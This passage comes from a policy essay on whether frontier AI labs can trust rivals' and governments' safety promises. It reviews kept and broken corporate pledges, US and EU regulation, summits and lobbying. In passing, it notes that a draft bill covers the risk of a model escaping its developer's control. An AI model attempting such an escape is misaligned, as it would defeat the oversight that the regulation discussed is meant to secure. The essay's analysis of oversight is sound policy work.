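These results count against the view that only an enforceable promise can change behaviour. They also support the idea that distrust causes defection, since people who have heard others promise to hold back are more willing to do so themselves. But besides building trust, conversation helps people understand the game, settle on a plan and feel part of a group, and it lets them scold whoever broke the last agreement. The cookie experiment with British children came closer to isolating the effect of the promise, because every child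 heard one short recorded message, although the comparison message sounded like a warning.

Outside the laboratory, people who share a resource can sometimes choose whom to rely on. Ostrom found that groups managing their own fisheries, forests or irrigation systems often limit use to permanent local residents, since neighbours with a long-term stake are more likely to be trustworthy. Frontier AI developers cannot choose their rivals in this way.

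### From players to company boards

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that people who doubt a partner's cooperation are less willing to cooperate themselves, which is one part of the claim about AI developers. They provide no evidence that developers doubt their rivals, or that doubt outweighs other motives when developers cut safety work. A more direct test would randomly give players in the AI race a rival who had kept or broken earlier promises, as Kidd's team did with children. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments and monitoring to future versions of their race, which would be a step towards this test.

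The players may not resemble a company's directors. The average player in the AI race was 28 years old, spent about 20 minutes on the study and could win a bonus of at most £5. Most players in the older laboratory games were students. Directors have advisers and months to think, and they can find out far more about their competitors than a stranger's last move.

The small sums may matter less than they seem to. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared experiments with the same balance of incentives but larger or smaller payoffs, and found no detectable difference in cooperation. But a university could afford all of those payoffs, while a lead in AI could be worth many billions of dollars, so people who keep a promise that costs them £2 might break one that costs them that much.

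Unlike the players, directors also make decisions with other people's money, and a director who slows down may have to justify the loss to shareholders. This could make boards less cooperative than the players. But directors have reasons for restraint that the anonymous players lacked: they may be personally liable for a disaster, they will meet their rivals again under their own names, and they have reputations to protect.

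The AI race also left out much of what makes AI safety a shared problem. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if she won, so a player had no reason to fear her rival's carelessness except that it might win him the prize. Trust would matter more if a rival's accident could also ruin the other company, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* does not test how people would behave in that case. Players also saw every choice their rival made, while labs do not, which makes it harder for labs to learn to trust a careful rival or to catch a careless one.

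The biggest difference between players in these experiments and AI companies may be experience. People in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned over many games that cooperation could benefit them, and the prospect of future rounds had only a small effect the first time they played. Companies have competed in many markets, but no board has completed a race to build the most capable AI. If directors learn as the players did, they may now behave more like players in their first game than in their fifteenth, and the prospect of meeting their rivals again may restrain them less than the theory suggests.

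## How AI companies have kept their voluntary pledges

The race to build the most capable AI isn't over, but the companies in it have been making public promises about safety since at least 2018. A lab deciding how far to trust a rival can look at how the rival has kept those promises. Most were voluntary, and most were made to governments or the public, not to other labs.

### The White House commitments

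In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero, and the top scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met only two of the three indicators.

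A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence that it had done what it promised. This standard is harsh, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. It is especially harsh for the commitment to protect model weights, since publishing details of a company's security could help thieves, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. Companies may have done much more than 17% of what they promised on security, but outsiders can't tell.

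The method is generous in other ways. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a constructive step even when their other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them had no models that produced either.

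The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, since it signed in July but scored 37%, while the other six original signatories averaged 74%. Those six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and most are very large companies, so signing early probably made little difference by itself.

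The study also does not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, all 16 reported what their models can do, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check, because it required a specific document by a specific date. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. Four more companies have since joined, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

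METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

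Some companies that did publish frameworks were slow to fulfill the whole pledge. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met it. xAI's current framework dates from August 2025, half a year after the deadline, though it updated an earlier version.

A company can publish a safety framework on time and still promise little in it. For the 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies. On safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. They complained that companies rarely state their danger thresholds in numbers. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. xAI does not define who decides whether to release a model, and its framework allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks found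 in testing.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Backing away from a pledge to pause is a worse sign than publishing a safety framework late, because pausing is a far greater sacrifice for a company than writing a framework.

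The grades deserve some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls they need. That objection does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

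Newer frameworks are also weaker evidence of a company's reliability than older ones, because a company that publishes a framework to meet a legal requirement may not keep a promise that no law enforces. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich to limit AI-generated deception in elections. They made eight commitments, including detecting and labelling fake content, working with outside experts and being open with the public about their efforts.

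The companies then had three opportunities to report what they had done: a letter from Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate Intelligence Committee, an update for the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of the signatories gave the senator some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the institute. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66% of their commitments.

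As in the White House study, the researchers relied on what companies reported. They accepted every claim without checking it, so 66% is the share of commitments that companies discussed, and the share they fulfilled may be much lower. But it is more reasonable to count silence as failure here, since the companies had promised openness and had been asked directly.

The answers varied in quality. Google described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measures. Only Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times. The better response to Warner suggests that companies take a pledge more seriously when someone with power over them asks about it, though his letter also came first, which could explain the difference.

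### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models, and it is one of a lab's largest costs.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to its new Superalignment team. It disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New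 Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%.

OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, but when members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether it would honour the promise, it said it was doing so. It said the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. NDTV reported that Altman repeated in August 2024 that at least 20% would go to safety efforts "across the entire company".

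The original wording allows this defence. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The four years run until July 2027, and the promise covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a share of its total that shrinks as it buys more. If ordinary product testing counts as safety work, OpenAI may already have kept its word. But the people who joined the team in 2023 had good reason to expect much more than they got, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

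Competition with other labs is only one possible reason for the shortfall. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources said chips became harder to get after Altman returned. One source disagreed, saying the problems had been there from the beginning.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its Charter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. Keeping this promise would require a far larger sacrifice from OpenAI than giving up a fifth of its chips. OpenAI wrote that it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a later essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI listed the clause among the ways it had tried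 to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not include the promise (Euronews, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI must "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This keeps the idea that safety may require working with rivals, but it sets no condition that would trigger this cooperation, and OpenAI could do everything it describes without giving up the lead.

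It is hard to say whether OpenAI has broken the promise. The new principles neither mention the Charter nor withdraw it, and OpenAI has always been the judge of whether a rival qualifies. Altman says the company must be ready to change its positions as it learns more and will be open about when and why its principles change, but the principles do not explain why this promise is missing. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides what OpenAI does. A lab close to AGI would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

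OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI replied that the new words served the same goal. The change received more attention than it deserves, because the new statement closely resembles the mission in the 2018 Charter, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and did not include the word "safely".

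### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to meet the Seoul commitment. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

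OpenAI's clause is a conditional commitment, a promise to act only if others do the same or only if a stated event occurs. OpenAI announced the clause, so using it would not break a promise. The clause fits the claim that unreliable commitments lead AI developers to discount long-term safety, because OpenAI would lower its safeguards in response to a rival's carelessness. It also gives other labs a reason to worry, because if several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, each citing the same rival. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute made this criticism of all the developers with frameworks.

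A conditional clause could also discourage carelessness, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. But a lab that releases a dangerous system has already accepted lower standards, and may not mind much if OpenAI does the same. The public announcement is the most useful part of the clause for rivals, since they would at least learn that OpenAI had changed its safeguards.

### Promises that companies kept

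Several smaller promises have a better record. In August 2024, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps and promised to log any changes. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. Anthropic was still doing this in 2026, though the published versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. In 2025, after unauthorised changes led xAI's Grok to censor some political answers and make racially charged statements, xAI promised to publish its own prompts and keep them up to date. It published them, but when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, the last update was from December 2025.

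OpenAI also seems to have kept a promise to its former employees. It had required people who left to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their shares. When this became public in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and would fix the paperwork. By August the company said it had changed its policies and would not enforce the old agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

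Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework have retained a softer promise that the company will "aim to" tell governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not contained. Meta promised in April 2026 to publish a full description of how it intends its models to behave. It had not done so by June, but two months is too short to call this a failure.

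In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to tell one another about flaws that could compromise their models' safety, attempts to break into the models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is the pledge most relevant to trust between labs. In February 2026 the Forum said its members had successfully shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what, so the claim rests on the industry's own word.

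Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. But it had earlier reversed a broader ban on military use, and so had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Do expensive promises fail more often?

The table sorts these cases by a rough judgement of what each promise cost, because companies do not publish the figures. The third column shows whether each promise depended on what rivals did.

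| Promise | Cost | Depended on rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House) | Low | No | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | No | 12 of 20 did, some late |
| Be open about election work | Low | No | Mixed |
| Publish system prompts (Anthropic, xAI) | Low | No | Anthropic did, xAI partly |
| Change exit agreements (OpenAI) | Low | No | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
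| Share threats and flaws with other labs | Low | Yes | Kept, by the Forum's account |
| Give 20% of compute to safety (OpenAI) | High | No | Team got far less; OpenAI says it is keeping the promise |
| Pause near danger thresholds (four labs) | High | Increasingly | Weakened or dropped |
| Ban military use (four labs) | High | No | Reversed |
| Limit military use (Anthropic) | High | No | Kept, at the cost of a contract |
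| Stop competing and assist a rival (OpenAI) | Very high | Yes | Missing from the 2026 principles |

Companies kept most of the promises that required little sacrifice, at least in part. Of the five that required large sacrifices, only Anthropic's limits on military use clearly held. This pattern fits the idea that companies keep promises when doing so requires little sacrifice, but the evidence is weak. Journalists are more likely to investigate a company that fails to provide a promised fifth of its computing power than one that fails to publish a promised web page, so broken promises are easier to find when they required large sacrifices. The four labs that retreated from pause pledges also watch one another, so their retreats are not independent cases.

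AI companies have also failed to keep some pledges that would cost them little. Eight of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on the commitment to pay outsiders to find flaws in their models, although the rewards would cost little compared with training a frontier model. A company with such a programme has every reason to advertise it, so one that doesn't mention a programme probably doesn't have one. Mistral could likewise write a safety framework for much less than it spends on a model, so neglect explains these failures better than cost does.

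Whether a pledge depends on rivals does not predict whether labs keep it. Information sharing about threats has succeeded even though it depends on other labs doing the same, but it takes little effort and every member gains from an early warning. OpenAI failed to keep its compute promise, which did not depend on competitors doing anything. Competition may have contributed to that failure, since chips that a safety team uses are not available for products, but this would be different from doubting that rivals would keep their promises. The pause pledges are the best evidence that such doubt matters, because some labs rewrote them to depend on competitors, though a lab that simply no longer wanted to pause could have made the same change.

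Many of the promises whose outcome is disputed are vaguely worded, so a company can avoid keeping them without openly breaking them. OpenAI never defined how to count the 20% of its computing power that it pledged to safety research, and it decides for itself whether a competitor is careful enough for OpenAI to help it.

### What a rival could infer

Another lab could estimate how likely OpenAI is to keep a promise with the simple rule for updating on kept and broken promises, p = (kept + 2) / (kept + broken + 3). It might count five promises as kept: publishing a safety framework, changing the exit agreements, sharing threats with other labs, giving the government access to models, and reporting on election work. It might count two as broken, the compute promise and the weakened pause pledge. The estimate would be 70%.

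But all five of the kept promises required little sacrifice. A joint slowdown would require a large one, so if the lab is considering it, the lab should give more weight to the two promises that also did. Counting only those two, the estimate falls to 2/5, or 40%, or to 50% if the lab accepts OpenAI's account of the compute promise and leaves it out. In the assurance game with a threshold of two thirds, the lab would keep up its safety work if it counted every promise equally and cut that work if it counted only those two.

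An estimate of 40% would still justify trying to cooperate if the labs expected to meet many times and could respond quickly to a breach, since cooperation in the repeated game required only about 6%. How quickly they could respond depends on the promise. Companies usually publish changes to their safety frameworks, so a rival can learn of a weakened pause pledge by reading the new version. But rivals could not see how many chips OpenAI gave its safety team, and the shortfall became public only after people resigned and others spoke to a journalist. A lab could reasonably rely on its rivals to publish documents and share warnings, but it should expect little from a promise to spend money or hold back a model unless it can check that the promise is being kept.

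## How far developers can rely on governments

Governments can bind every lab at once, but a developer that slows down before the law requires it takes a risk. Suppose it expects Congress to require six months of safety testing from all labs next year, so it starts its own tests now. If the law passes, its rivals will soon face the same delay. But if the law never passes, or the next president stops enforcing it, the developer will have accepted a six-month delay that its rivals can avoid.

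Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think labs want the government to verify any slowdown. Labs may also need its permission, since competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel. But they can do some things alone. According to ABC News, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

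A developer that relies on a future law needs several events to happen in a row. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the law passes, a 70% chance that the law, once passed, survives the next election, and an 80% chance that officials then enforce it against every rival. The chance of all three is about 34%, far below the two thirds that a lab needed in the assurance game. Even if each step were 85% likely, the chance of all three would be only about 61%.

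### Promises that stop being worth keeping

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why a well-meaning government may break its word. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people build anyway, dams become the best policy because the government will want to protect them. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government was sincere and has learned nothing new.

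A government might announce that it will block any model whose developer skipped safety tests. But if a developer skips them and builds the most capable model in the world, the government would give up an economic and military advantage by blocking it. Developers that expect the government to relent have less reason to run the tests.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

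Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how the English government came to be trusted to repay its debts. Seventeenth-century English kings often forced subjects to lend them money and then repaid it late or not at all. After the revolution of 1688, the king could no longer raise taxes or rewrite loans without the consent of Parliament, which represented many of the lenders, and he lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 because people were willing to lend. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

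Later historians dispute how quickly the revolution of 1688 led lenders to trust Britain's government. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the country's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades afterwards, and rose and fell mainly with its wars. If good institutions take that long to earn trust, new ones for AI may come too late to reassure labs that expect a decisive lead within a few years.

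In the United States, a president can issue an executive order alone, and the next president can cancel it alone. Passing or repealing a law normally requires both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. A developer should therefore trust a law more than an order, but these requirements also make a law slower to pass.

### Washington's changes of course

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Republican platform had promised the repeal before the election, so developers had clear warning that the order might not last.

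States then became the main source of binding rules, and politicians in Washington repeatedly tried to override (preempt) them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a draft House bill proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress enacted neither override, so a developer that counted on California's 2025 transparency law staying in force would have been right so far, though it had reason to worry with each attempt to override state laws.

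The White House changed direction in 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but took them seriously after Anthropic announced in April its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump then issued an executive order that gave the government a larger role. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to go further and make testing for the most serious risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

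The government also showed that it could stop a model. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended them to comply with export controls, and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Because both leading labs faced restrictions, each should have been a little reassured about the other. But Nolan also reports that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so neither lab could tell what would trigger the next restriction or whether it would apply to everyone.

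In September, Amodei, Altman and other industry leaders called for a slower pace, but Trump rejected the idea. TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier* reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way". Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that he also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" As in the flood-plain problem, a president who sees the contest this way would find it hard to block a leading American model, even if he had promised to.

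His administration did not reject every proposal, however. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November the administration had issued a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended that the industry take steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By the end of 2026, a lab could reasonably have expected some federal support for outside checks, but very little for a slowdown.

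### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to write lasting rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

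The three-year override came from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In July the sponsors replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which overrides less state law and has stronger audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the new bill cut the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of large frontier developers.

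*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Congressman Peters, a supporter, praised its uniform standards in a statement on Capitol Releases as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Uniform rules would help reduce distrust between labs, since each could expect its rivals across the country to face the same demands.

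Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would let the government block some unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in court. By mid-September, the senators had not published the text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess.

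In October Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

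The October draft was weaker than what Anthropic had asked for in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its June framework, Amodei had proposed that either a government agency or private evaluators under government inspection should test models. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence. Charlie Bullock in effect told Stanciuc's readers that auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks. *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also opposed overriding state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

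Anthropic said that the wording on state laws in its draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put the June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is telling Congress what they would accept.

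In November Amodei proposed broader principles for legislation, including audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that Democratic control of both chambers could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto a bill, so a developer deciding in December whether to slow down had little reason to expect a binding federal rule by any particular date.

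### Europe's timetable

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that begin in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, asked to postpone some of them.

| Rules | Original start | Latest start under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
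| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to the later dates. A company that had paid to prepare its hiring software for August 2026 lost some of the benefit, while a competitor that had waited saved money. If governments often postpone deadlines, companies will learn to wait before preparing for them.

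The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, but the duties that matter most to frontier developers began on time. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can fine them from August 2026. The code of practice that explains how to comply was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, only weeks before the duties began. The EU has therefore been more reliable than the US government on frontier models. However, its rules cover models that companies offer in Europe, so they would be less help to a lab worried about a rival's secret internal model.

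### What states have promised one another

Governments have also made promises at international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to work together to identify the risks of frontier AI. They also supported an international scientific report, which was published in full in January 2025.

Governments, like the companies, were readier to produce a report than to limit what anyone could build. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. The joint statement from that next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The name of the summits also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action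 Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

The United States and China have made few promises to each other about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible but easy to make, since neither country had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's command systems.

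Reactions in both the United States and China to the slowdown calls of September 2026 plainly showed distrust. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. According to TechRadar, Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. Beijing could see an offer to slow down together as a way to preserve that advantage.

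Yet the same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not slow either country down, but each can use it to learn whether the other reports accidents promptly and truthfully.

China's policy in late 2026 combined safety rules with tighter control of its technology. In November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. In October the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The safety law could restrain Chinese labs, which would answer one American objection to slowing down. But Beijing did not offer it as part of a bargain, and American labs would still need a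 way to tell whether officials enforced it against China's strongest developers.

### The case for changing the rules

A government that never changes its policies is also of little use if the technology changes every few months. Amodei gives two reasons why he did not want detailed rules in 2023 and 2024. One comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices, and Amodei called for mandatory testing only when he thought the dangers had become clear.

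A fixed number in a law can also go out of date. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but better methods can produce an equally dangerous model with fewer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and it lets the Commission change that threshold without new legislation.

A developer need not worry that a rule can change, as long as it changes for everyone by a known procedure. To hold back, the developer needs to believe that its rivals will face whatever rule applies. The problem Kydland and Prescott described arises when officials can drop a rule because enforcing it has become inconvenient.

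The European delay falls somewhere between the two. The Commission argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were not ready. That is a good reason, though European officials had set the deadline themselves. The American revocation of 2025 is harder to defend as a case of learning. Its supporters said Biden's order held back innovation, but they had no new evidence that advanced models were safer than he had thought, and they did not replace the order's reporting duties.

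### Companies that lobby against the rules

Companies are partly responsible for the unreliability they complain about if they help defeat or weaken laws that would bind their rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder transparency law passed a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that stricter bills also failed elsewhere, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

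People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group formed in 2025 to oppose what it considered excessive regulation, began with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI itself has worked against mandatory audits in several states.

Anthropic's leaked draft is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thinks the company put its business interests first, and warns that a weak law could prevent a stronger one later. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A company that wanted protection from reckless rivals should have wanted a government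 able to stop them quickly, but the draft would have made that difficult.

The government had just suspended Anthropic's models for twenty days under rules that few people understood. Even in June, Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring officials to go to court would have provided one such safeguard. The draft may therefore reflect distrust of the government as well as commercial interest, and its terms alone cannot show which mattered more.

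Other evidence suggests that the companies are not to blame for everything. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. When Congress considered the ten-year ban on state rules, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times, according to *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Industry lobbying also does not always succeed. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously, although several large technology companies and investors had supported overriding state laws.

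Lobbying also explains some failures better than others. It probably helped weaken state laws and may have slowed Congress. But Trump revoked Biden's order after winning an election in which his party had promised to do so, and his administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against the companies' commercial interests. Elections and rivalry with China would make the federal government hard to rely on even if no AI company lobbied. A lab that helped defeat a rule has a poor excuse if it cites the rule's absence, but a competitor that supported the rule still has to decide what to do without it.

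## Is distrust the reason? Anthropic's pause pledge and the rival explanations

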